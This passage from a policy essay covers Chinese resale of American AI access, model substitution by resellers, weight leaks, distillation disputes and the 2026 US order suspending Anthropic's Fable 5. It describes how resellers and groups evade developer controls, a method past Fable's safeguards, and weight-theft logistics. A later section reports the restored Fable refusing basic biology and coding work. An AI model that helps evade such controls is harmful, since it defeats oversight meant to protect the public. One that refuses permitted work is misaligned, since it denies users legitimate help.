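The resellers are known in Chinese as transfer stations. They take a customer's request, pass it to the American developer as if it were their own, and send back the answer. Customers can pay in yuan through ordinary Chinese payment apps. Qian says customers include professors, students, technology workers, independent developers and hobbyists, as well as companies that use the service internally or build it into their own products. The White House and Anthropic have described networks of false accounts as tools of a few Chinese AI laboratories that want to copy American models, but Qian argues that the laboratories are only one part of a much larger market.

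Resellers commonly charge one yuan (about 14 US cents) for usage that Anthropic would bill at one dollar. Some charge 10% of the official rate or less. China Newsweek's *Is This "Effortless" Business About to Go Cold?* (2026) found advertisements at 7%, and a reseller told the magazine that rivals went as low as 3%. He estimated that a newcomer could start a reselling business with 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $300 to $700).

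Resold AI is cheaper than the official service, whereas smuggled goods usually cost more than legal ones, and growers in Madhya Pradesh pay extra for herbicide-tolerant cotton seed. Some sellers split a flat-rate subscription among many customers or resell other people's unused allowance. Others get accounts bought with stolen credit cards, which cost them almost nothing. A seller can also save money by substituting a cheaper model, or earn more by selling records of customers' conversations. Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit came from these records, though she could not verify how many resellers sell them or to whom.

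Lifting the block probably wouldn't end the trade, because resellers offer such a large discount. If Anthropic opened in China at its normal prices, a customer now paying a tenth of the official rate would have to pay ten times as much for legal access. Some would pay it for reliability and privacy, and companies with secrets to protect already tend to avoid resellers. But for many students and hobbyists, the official price is probably as much of a barrier as the block. Gujarat's growers faced a similar choice after 2002, when legal Bt seed cost more than illegal seed.

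The trade is hard to shut down because few people run all of it. One group of suppliers obtains accounts, another handles foreign payments, and technical specialists watch for changes in the developer's controls. The reseller buys from all of them and sells to customers, including smaller resellers who repackage the access for sale on shopping sites. When Anthropic suspends one reseller's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and another reseller can take over. Gujarat's illegal seed business was also a loose network, but it depended on parent lines and skilled growers, whereas a new AI reseller can start with free software and an online tutorial.

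Anthropic has kept adding controls. In April 2026 it began asking selected users to prove their identity. In July it moved against overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies and against resellers, according to Xinzhiyuan's *Anthropic Plans to Block All Underground Channels* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Qian writes that each new control has raised the cost of access and created business for people who can get past it. But in October, Yuan's *A Brief History of Claude Account Bans* (2026) still described a market in accounts and resold access. The low prices of early summer suggest that the extra costs had not made access scarce, unless the cheapest sellers were not supplying Claude.

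Chinese authorities have put some pressure on sellers too. In May 2026 a Shanghai reseller announced that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models and that he expected to be convicted. The case did not concern his failure to file an AI service. On 8 June the Ministry of State Security warned that some resellers sold users' data, substituted weaker models or planted malicious code. China Newsweek reports that at least one other operator closed after the Shanghai arrest and that some wholesalers began to demand an official internet licence from anyone reselling their access. Qian judged in May that Beijing had little desire to keep its developers away from American models.

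That limits what we can learn from China about a frontier AI licence. The main barrier on the American side is a company's terms of service, and Xinzhiyuan notes that breaking them is at most a breach of contract. China has a law, but the government has seldom enforced it against resellers. The trade therefore shows how people get round a barrier that a private company defends largely by itself. A government that prosecuted resellers and their payment providers might restrict access more effectively.

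### How big is it?

Nobody knows how much access is resold. The best financial clue is in the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. Yuan reports that 5–7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.65–2.31 billion of about $33 billion, came from customers it later found to have broken its rules. Anthropic also closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the closures, so its controls also shut out some legitimate customers.

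Yuan assumes that Chinese users contributed a considerable part of this revenue, but the prospectus figures cover every kind of violation in every country. The figures also omit customers whom Anthropic never caught, and accounts opened for free credit add no revenue, however heavily their buyers use them. The figures could therefore overstate or understate the size of the resale trade.

Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and Qian suspects that some of it was Chinese traffic routed through Singapore. She says she has reached Claude from China that way herself. But Singapore is also a rich city with many technology companies, so its ranking doesn't indicate how much of the traffic is Chinese.

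*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from two large AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects with public code that used commercial models. Of these, 21 (23%) sent requests to at least one unofficial reseller. This is the closest figure to a leakage rate, but it covers only researchers who published their code, in a year when most of today's controls did not exist.

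### The CISPA audit

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at CISPA, a German centre for information security, investigated whether resellers supplied the models they advertised. They searched GitHub for other projects that used the same resellers, and repeated the search until they found no new services. They identified 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and only one service had a valid corporate registration. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

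The researchers tested three of the 17 services, choosing popular ones that offered the models they needed. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek through each service, for a total of 24 combinations of model and service, or endpoints. None of the models was Claude, so the audit does not directly measure the goods that Qian describes.

The worst result was on medical questions, which Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered correctly 83.82% of the time through the official channel but only about 37% of the time through each of the three resellers. Other models did much better, and on a set of difficult science questions, one reseller's version of GPT-5-mini slightly outscored the official one.

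Zhang and colleagues identified the models by fingerprinting: they sent each endpoint a fixed set of questions, measured how far its answers were from those of known models, and picked the closest match. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Three more endpoints matched the advertised model but gave answers unusually far from the official version's. In a trial with known models, the method was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an endpoint that served the advertised model in 3% of cases, so false flags would account for about one of the 11 mismatches at most.

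Some of the failures look like cheating. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model that costs far less to run. But at four of the 11 endpoints, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A dishonest seller would have little reason to make that substitution, so it may reflect careless labelling or a mistake in the test.

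The two headline results also concern different failures. Gemini-2.5-flash, the model that did so badly on the medical questions, passed the identity test at all three resellers. The resellers may have been running the right model with poor settings or cutting its answers short. The researchers say they cannot determine the cause from performance alone. Qian cites the medical score as evidence that model swapping was widespread across 17 services, a stronger claim than the audit supports. Zhang and colleagues decline to extend their findings to the 14 services they did not test.

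Even so, customers can hardly tell a good reseller from a bad one, much like the Pakistani growers who paid for Bt cotton and got ordinary plants. A buyer may notice a weak model only on a difficult task. Some resellers are also a security risk, which is worse than poor quality. Another research group tested more than 400 resellers and found nine that inserted malicious code into their replies, China Newsweek reports. That is only about 2%, but programmers often run the code that a model gives them.

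### The developer loses sight of the user

Resale weakens the control that hosted access gives a developer. The developer sees the reseller's account and location, while the reseller knows more about the person who wrote the request. Qian writes that if the developer closes the account, suppliers can replace it within hours. She argues that a terrorist could get access through the same resale trade that a student uses.

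Some protection remains, because each genuine request still reaches the developer's servers and the developer can refuse a dangerous one whoever sent it. If the developer switched the model off, resellers would have nothing genuine left to sell. But the developer can no longer connect one person's requests over time, keep a banned user out, or give trusted customers more freedom than strangers. A licence that relied on checking customers' identities would have the same weakness. The reseller may also keep copies of the answers, which other companies can use to train their own models.

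Criminals already use resold access to AI models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The Centre attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets one program send requests to another, here an AI model. Martin does not say how many attackers used resellers or whether any resellers were Chinese. An attacker who loses a resold account can switch to an open model.

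## Leaked, stolen and imitated models

Switching off a developer's servers would stop resellers, but not anyone who held a copy of the weights. Gujarat's seed growers likewise kept breeding from Navbharat's cotton after the company left the business. In the best-known leak of weights, the developer had first shared them under a licence that restricted who could have the file.

### The LLaMA leak

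In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA. It offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. On 3 March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies then spread by torrent, a way of sharing files directly between downloaders, with no central server to shut down. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reported that Meta had been taking requests for only about a week.

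Within weeks, programmers had published modified versions and software that ran the smaller models on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford University trained a version called Alpaca to follow instructions, but held back its weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* points out the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. Brazil's 2003 decree also favored rule-breakers, since only farmers who had defied the ban had GM seed to plant.

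In July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone who accepted its terms, including most businesses. The leak may have made this decision easier, but Meta had talked from the start about widening access.

The leak took only a week, so impatience is a weak explanation for it. The licence did exclude businesses and hobbyists, so many people who wanted the model could not lawfully get it, and this probably gave somebody a reason to leak the weights. But the leak was possible because Meta had given outsiders a file that they could copy perfectly, with little more than a promise to stop them passing it on. OpenAI had withheld the weights of GPT-3 from outside researchers since 2020, and no copy became public.

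### What has got out since

In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its older models. Here too, the developer had given an outsider the file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of a leading model.

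No theft of model weights from a leading closed laboratory appears to have become public since then. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a June 2026 essay, lists several other security lapses. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed information about an unreleased model and, later that month, the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

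Know-how may be easier to steal than weights. In 2024 American prosecutors accused a former Google engineer of passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A later RAND report explains that a developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its training methods also exist in documents, conversations and employees' heads. A. Q. Khan's customers bought similar know-how about centrifuges.

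A careful theft of weights would probably not become public. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks a government would be unlikely to publish a stolen model, because exposure would harm it diplomatically. The developer could recognise a published copy, for example if it had trained the model to give a telltale response to a secret phrase. A government that kept the model for its own use would run less risk of discovery.

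### The Mythos incident

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. It gave about 40 companies, including Microsoft and Apple, access so that they could strengthen their defences before any wider release. A small group on Discord, a chat service, was using the model the same day.

One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group combined that person's access with information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company, and guessed where Anthropic was hosting the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the group had used Mythos continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

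The word "leaked" in the headline is misleading, because nothing in the account suggests that anyone obtained the weights. The group used a hosted model without authorisation, and Anthropic could stop this by cutting off its access, an option Meta did not have in 2023.

David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also said that China must already have got in, which was a guess. But he was right that wide access makes a leak more likely, since each added user is another account that somebody can misuse.

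### How well laboratories guard their weights

Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers that each could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the defences could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, such as state agencies |
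| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

They identified about 38 kinds of attack, roughly a dozen of which were probably feasible only for governments. One weakness is often enough to compromise a laboratory. In 2024 they judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a detailed standard for the top security level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

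*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading laboratories at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures. Anthropic, for instance, allows only approved programs to run on some systems and limits how fast data can leave its network. Lisa Thiergart gave a lower estimate in an undated talk, *Security*, saying most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Both estimates are informal because the laboratories do not publish enough for outsiders to check them.

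*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that security level 3 (SL3) suits current models because criminals who stole the weights might publish them. Stopping a determined government would take SL5, but the article advises against one company adopting SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would then rush it.

### What a thief would need

A farmer could plant a packet of Navbharat seed in an ordinary field, but the resources a thief would need to use stolen weights depend on the size of the model.

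Developers of the leading closed models generally keep their size secret, so Kimi K3 will have to serve as the example. Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced this open-weight model in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or learned numbers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot trained it to work with numbers stored in a 4-bit format, as the research notes *Kimi K3* record. Four bits are half a byte, so:

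file size = 2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

That fits on one portable drive. To run the model at a useful speed, though, the thief has to load the whole file into the memory of specialised chips called accelerators. Each accelerator in Nvidia's GB200 system has about 186 gigabytes:

1,400 ÷ 186 ≈ 7.5

The thief therefore needs at least eight accelerators to hold the weights, and more memory to process requests. A model of the same size stored at 16 bits per number would fill 5.6 terabytes and need 31 accelerators. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* said running K3 well takes GB200 or newer GB300 equipment, which costs $4–6 million for a rack of 72. By contrast, one early user ran the smallest leaked LLaMA model in about 22 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming card could supply.

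File size also explains why limits on outgoing data help. At 1 gigabit per second, 1.4 terabytes would take about three hours to transfer. At 10 megabits per second it would take 13 days, which would give the security team more time to notice.

The cost of hardware would not limit a stolen model to a few users for long if whoever held it sold hosted access. A thief could also rent accelerators by the hour, although the cloud company might ask questions. One skilled holder could supply thousands of users who could not run the model themselves, so weights are more like the parent lines used to produce Gujarat's hybrid seed than the packets of seed sold in shops.

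### Copying without the file

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers to a large set of prompts, which requires no break-in. A Stanford team made an early example, Alpaca, by training it on answers from an OpenAI model.

In the original 2015 method, the student learned to match the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next word. Commercial services don't reveal all those probabilities, so outsiders usually train on the teacher's text alone, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 Interconnects article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Outsiders especially want the teacher's written reasoning, which developers often hide.

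Training on answers is only an early step. The developer then has the student attempt many tasks and rewards its successes, a process called reinforcement learning. The student has to generate most of those attempts itself, which takes a lot of computing power. Distillation can therefore save time for a capable laboratory, but it won't give an ordinary user a frontier model.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude in breach of its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

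| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading other models' answers, replacements for politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, coordinating tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The companies accessed Claude through resellers, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

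In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency made similar accusations against six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. China's commerce ministry rejected them the next day as having no factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In July the ministry had responded to American threats of sanctions by saying that many American companies distilled Chinese models too. It also argued that Chinese models were coming out at nearly the same time as American ones, though they could still have been distilled from earlier American models.

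### Does distillation explain Chinese progress?

Anthropic claims that these laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the American agencies went further, calling distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

Several people who follow model training closely think that is exaggerated. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for training a large model. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he guesses 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per exchange, or about 150–400 billion tokens in all. That is far more than the 20 billion in a comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on. So much data could noticeably improve a model, but Lambert doubts it was a crucial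 factor. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, calls distillation helpful but "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress.

*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the newsletter Interconnected, describes distillation as a shortcut for independent laboratories that are short of good training data. It says laboratories inside large technology companies need distillation less because they have data from their other businesses. It noted that Anthropic had not accused any of these laboratories, but the agencies later named Alibaba, which weakens the distinction.

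Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 and its predecessor by distilling 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced generally available model. Lambert replies in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3 much. Both could be correct, because requests sent to Fable 5 don't show how much its answers improved K3.

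Everyone in this dispute has something at stake. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Lambert builds open models and uses similar methods. The sceptics still have the stronger technical argument, because answers from Claude cannot replace the computing power and engineering that the rest of training requires. If American developers stopped distillation completely, they would probably slow some Chinese laboratories rather than halt them.

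### Would a longer wait encourage theft?

Banerjee argues that a model is more valuable to a thief before the public can use it. Once the developer sells access, it can probably undercut anyone selling a stolen copy, but before release the thief has no such competitor. A government might also want an unreleased model that could speed up its own AI research. Slow licensing would extend the period in which a stolen copy is scarce. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that laboratories hold internal versions without safety restrictions, which would be especially dangerous if leaked or stolen.

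Open-weight models limit this premium. If they trail a stolen model by six months, that model loses much of its resale value after about that long, even if the official review lasts two years. The gap can also shrink unexpectedly. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), but K3 came close in July 2026.

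The opposite argument is that delay limits how many people have the weights. LLaMA leaked after Meta sent copies to researchers, and Mistral's model leaked through a customer. Nevo and colleagues advise developers to keep weights on a small number of monitored systems and give fewer people access to them. A developer waiting for approval can do both more easily than one serving the public through several cloud companies. Outsiders also cannot distil a model until they can query it.

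For ordinary users, the second argument seems stronger. Gujarat's farmers could buy illegal seed in a shop, but ordinary users cannot copy a model that its developer has never released, and most would use another model instead. For a government, however, an unreleased model could be worth a serious hacking operation, and SL3 defences are not enough to stop one.

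## The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The more widely available of the two, Claude Fable 5, became available again 19 days later. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote in Lawfare that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The United States has no licensing law for AI, so this is the closest it has come to refusing a licence for a frontier model.

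Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order stated that nothing in the section on this framework authorised a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

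Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards meant to stop people from using its hacking abilities. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive work. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans too. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

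On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

### What the government was afraid of

Officials acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials believed the method unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Several sources said the government had told the company that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that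 the company never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic describes a much smaller problem. It says the method led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to at least eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all succeeded. The company had a commercial interest in the result, but other researchers could repeat the comparison if they had the Amazon report. The officials quoted by Fox Business were anonymous and gave no examples. If Anthropic is right, the order removed very little danger, because an attacker could have done the same with models that stayed on sale.

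To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's public explanation was vaguer. He wrote about ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

Some observers suspected that a grudge motivated the June order. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought contract terms prohibiting their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). That explanation became less convincing two weeks after the June order, when the government also restricted OpenAI.

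### OpenAI's turn

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and planned a normal launch. On 26 June it released the model to only about 20 partners, with the government approving each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder quotes a memo from OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, saying that approval would be "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but objected to it as a "long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the limited release.

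The agencies finished their voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

### Was this a licence?

The letter of 12 June legally imposed a licence requirement. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to notify one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes.

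It is doubtful that Commerce had the power to do this with a hosted model, for reasons set out in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology is not a release.

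The Commerce Department's best reply would be that a user can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But the same rules exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

Fable was already on sale, so its case was not pre-approval in the usual sense. It was closer to the American drug law of 1906, which covered only drugs already on the market. GPT-5.6 is a much better example of pre-approval, since officials examined it before its general release and OpenAI waited for their agreement. OpenAI behaved as though the government approves releases, but a White House official denied that it does, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report.

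People who disagree about most AI policy agreed that this was licensing. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no developer could regard the framework as voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic. The free-market Cato Institute opposes an FDA for AI, but thought this arrangement worse than a formal licence because such an agency would at least have to give technical reasons and face oversight from Congress.

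Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. The delays were short compared with those for GM crops, but neither company knew beforehand what test it had to pass or how long the decision would take.

### Did users move to Chinese models?

Commentators quickly predicted that Chinese developers would gain from the order. Within days, the Beijing company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model no government could withdraw. Its shares rose by more than 30% in a day (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Lower prices also made Chinese models attractive. A million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, compared with $50 from Fable 5.

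The most detailed usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) collected OpenRouter's weekly traffic for June, and the last two columns here are calculated from those figures. The Chinese developers are DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.ai.

| Week in June 2026 | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) | Five Chinese developers' share |
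|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8: before Fable 5 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 66.8% |
| 9–15: release and shutdown | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 67.6% |
| 16–22: Fable 5 offline | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 67.2% |
| 23–29: Fable 5 offline | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 65.8% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took the share Anthropic lost. This conclusion depends on comparing the shutdown with the week of Fable's launch, when curiosity had probably increased Anthropic's traffic. At the end of June, with its best model switched off, Anthropic still handled about a fifth more text than in the week before the launch. Many of Fable's users may have gone back to Opus 4.8.

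The Chinese developers' combined share hardly changed. In the published table, GLM's share rose from zero to 6.7% while DeepSeek's fell from 28.9% to 22.1%, so much of the movement may have been between Chinese models. The zero is wrong, because the article's daily figures show an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which is 441 billion a week, or 1.8% of the total. These numbers are accurate enough to rule out a rush to Chinese models, but not to measure a shift of one or two percentage points.

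GLM-5.2 would have attracted users even without the Commerce Department's order. *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that it came second only to Opus 4.8 on three tests of long coding tasks. Because GLM-5.2 appeared just after the shutdown, the traffic figures cannot separate the effect of the order from the appeal of a cheap new model.

Chinese models had also led on OpenRouter for months. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported in February that Chinese models had a majority share, although other accounts say the 61% covered only the ten most popular models. Chinese models overtook American ones in weekly traffic in March, according to SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*.

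American companies' use of Chinese models is slightly better evidence for a lasting effect. Quartz (2026) reported on 7 July that these companies had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter traffic to Chinese models every week since early February, with a peak of 46%. Later that month the share reached about 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. But Fable was back by then, and Moonshot had just released Kimi K3. Some companies may have decided that American models were no longer dependable. Others were trying to save money, the reason founders gave in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*.

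OpenRouter also attracts the customers most likely to switch. Ramp, which tracks business spending, found a much smaller change among its customers. Fortune (2026) reports that, of those that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open-weight models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, and that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

Token counts overstate cheap models' share of revenue. In August, Anthropic's models handled about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but brought in roughly half of the money spent there, according to Fortune (2026). Price per token also overstates how much buyers save on a whole task with GLM-5.2, which used about 42,000 tokens in one comparison where GPT-5.5 used 16,000.

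All of this was substitution, since Americans and most other users could lawfully switch to a Chinese model. Switching could still have undermined the purpose of the order. Officials were worried about models' ability to find security bugs, and Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that researchers found GLM-5.2 as good at this as the latest American models, though worse at other tasks.

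### No known evasion

No one is known to have used Fable 5 without permission during the shutdown. Anthropic had switched off the service, so resellers had no real access to sell. Someone could have sold a weaker model under Fable's name, but a buyer defrauded in this way would not have evaded the order.

Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, compared the order to American attempts in the 1990s to restrict exports of encryption software, which mostly failed. The comparison would be fair for an open-weight model, which people can copy as they copied encryption programs, but Fable's users could only access it through Anthropic's servers.

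A ban that Anthropic could have applied only to foreigners would have been a better test of evasion. Foreign customers would have had a reason to borrow an American's account or route their requests through an American company. Because Anthropic shut out everyone, there were no legal users whose access they could have used.

The partial return of Mythos created a narrow opening of this sort. The letter of 26 June, which Tech Policy Press quotes, dropped the licence requirement for named organisations and their foreign employees. The Discord group that reached Mythos Preview in April had relied partly on one member's access through work.

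### Governments look for other suppliers

Before the order, institutions in about 15 countries had access to Anthropic's Mythos models through its programme for cyber defenders. They and the US National Security Agency lost access on the same day as everyone else.

Austria's minister for digital affairs, Alexander Pröll, responded by asking the European Commission to explore bringing Anthropic to the EU with an offer of "legal certainty, market access, capital". He did not say whether he meant a subsidiary, European data storage or something looser, and admitted that many people would be sceptical. Relocation might not have solved the problem. The June letters covered re-exports as well as exports, so American rules might still have applied to the model in a European data centre.

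In South Korea, the founder of the AI company Upstage called AI a "strategic national asset" and urged the country to become as self-reliant as possible. The government had already launched a competition to develop Korean-language models, so the order strengthened an existing policy. Officials in Japan suggested turning to OpenAI for help with cyber defence. That would have replaced one American supplier with another, and within two weeks the US government was choosing OpenAI's customers too.

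The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* recommended that governments make sure businesses can switch quickly to non-American models running in non-American data centres, as a cheaper precaution than building a national model. This would protect businesses from another sudden shutdown, but it would also make an American licence easier to avoid.

### Did the customers come back?

Fable returned with stricter safeguards. Subscribers could at first use it for up to half of their weekly allowance, after which they would have to buy credits. Some complained that it now refused basic biology questions and more coding work. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic extended subscribers' access until 12 July and promised to reduce false alarms.

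The announcement of Fable's return drew 12 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News, far fewer than the shutdown had. This indicates that people had lost interest in the story, not that they had stopped using the model. Anthropic has not published figures for Fable's use before and after the order, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the original users came back.

Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic was about 12% in August, lower than at the end of June. If the shutdown had been the main cause of the decline, the share should have recovered once Fable was available again. The continued fall fits better with competition from cheaper models, though the two figures may be based on different ways of counting traffic. The research firm Forrester judged that Anthropic's direct losses were limited, because businesses had not had time to build Fable into their systems.

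### What a permanent ban would change

The order showed that the US government can have a hosted model switched off worldwide within hours if its developer cooperates. It is much weaker evidence about whether people would accept losing a model for good. Fable had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic was promising to bring it back as soon as possible, so most customers could wait. Navbharat's illegal cotton had three seasons to win over growers, and a market in stolen or imitated models would also need time to develop.

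Customers in June could also keep using every other American model. Some may have switched to OpenAI, whose share of OpenRouter traffic rose from 2.9% in the week of the shutdown to 4.5% two weeks later. A permanent licensing rule would presumably cover all the leading American developers. If it delayed each of their new models by a year, customers who wanted something better than last year's models would have to look abroad or get round the rule.

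The Economist called a permanent block unworkable because Chinese developers would catch up within months, or a year at most. Washington could try to ban Chinese models too. According to eWeek, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has raised the possibility of sanctions on foreign models built with stolen American technology. But China's home market is big enough to support its developers without American customers.

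A long block might slow those developers a little by denying them new models to distil. In June 2026, they had access to Fable for three days before the shutdown and could still query Opus 4.8 throughout it.

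## What decides how much leaks

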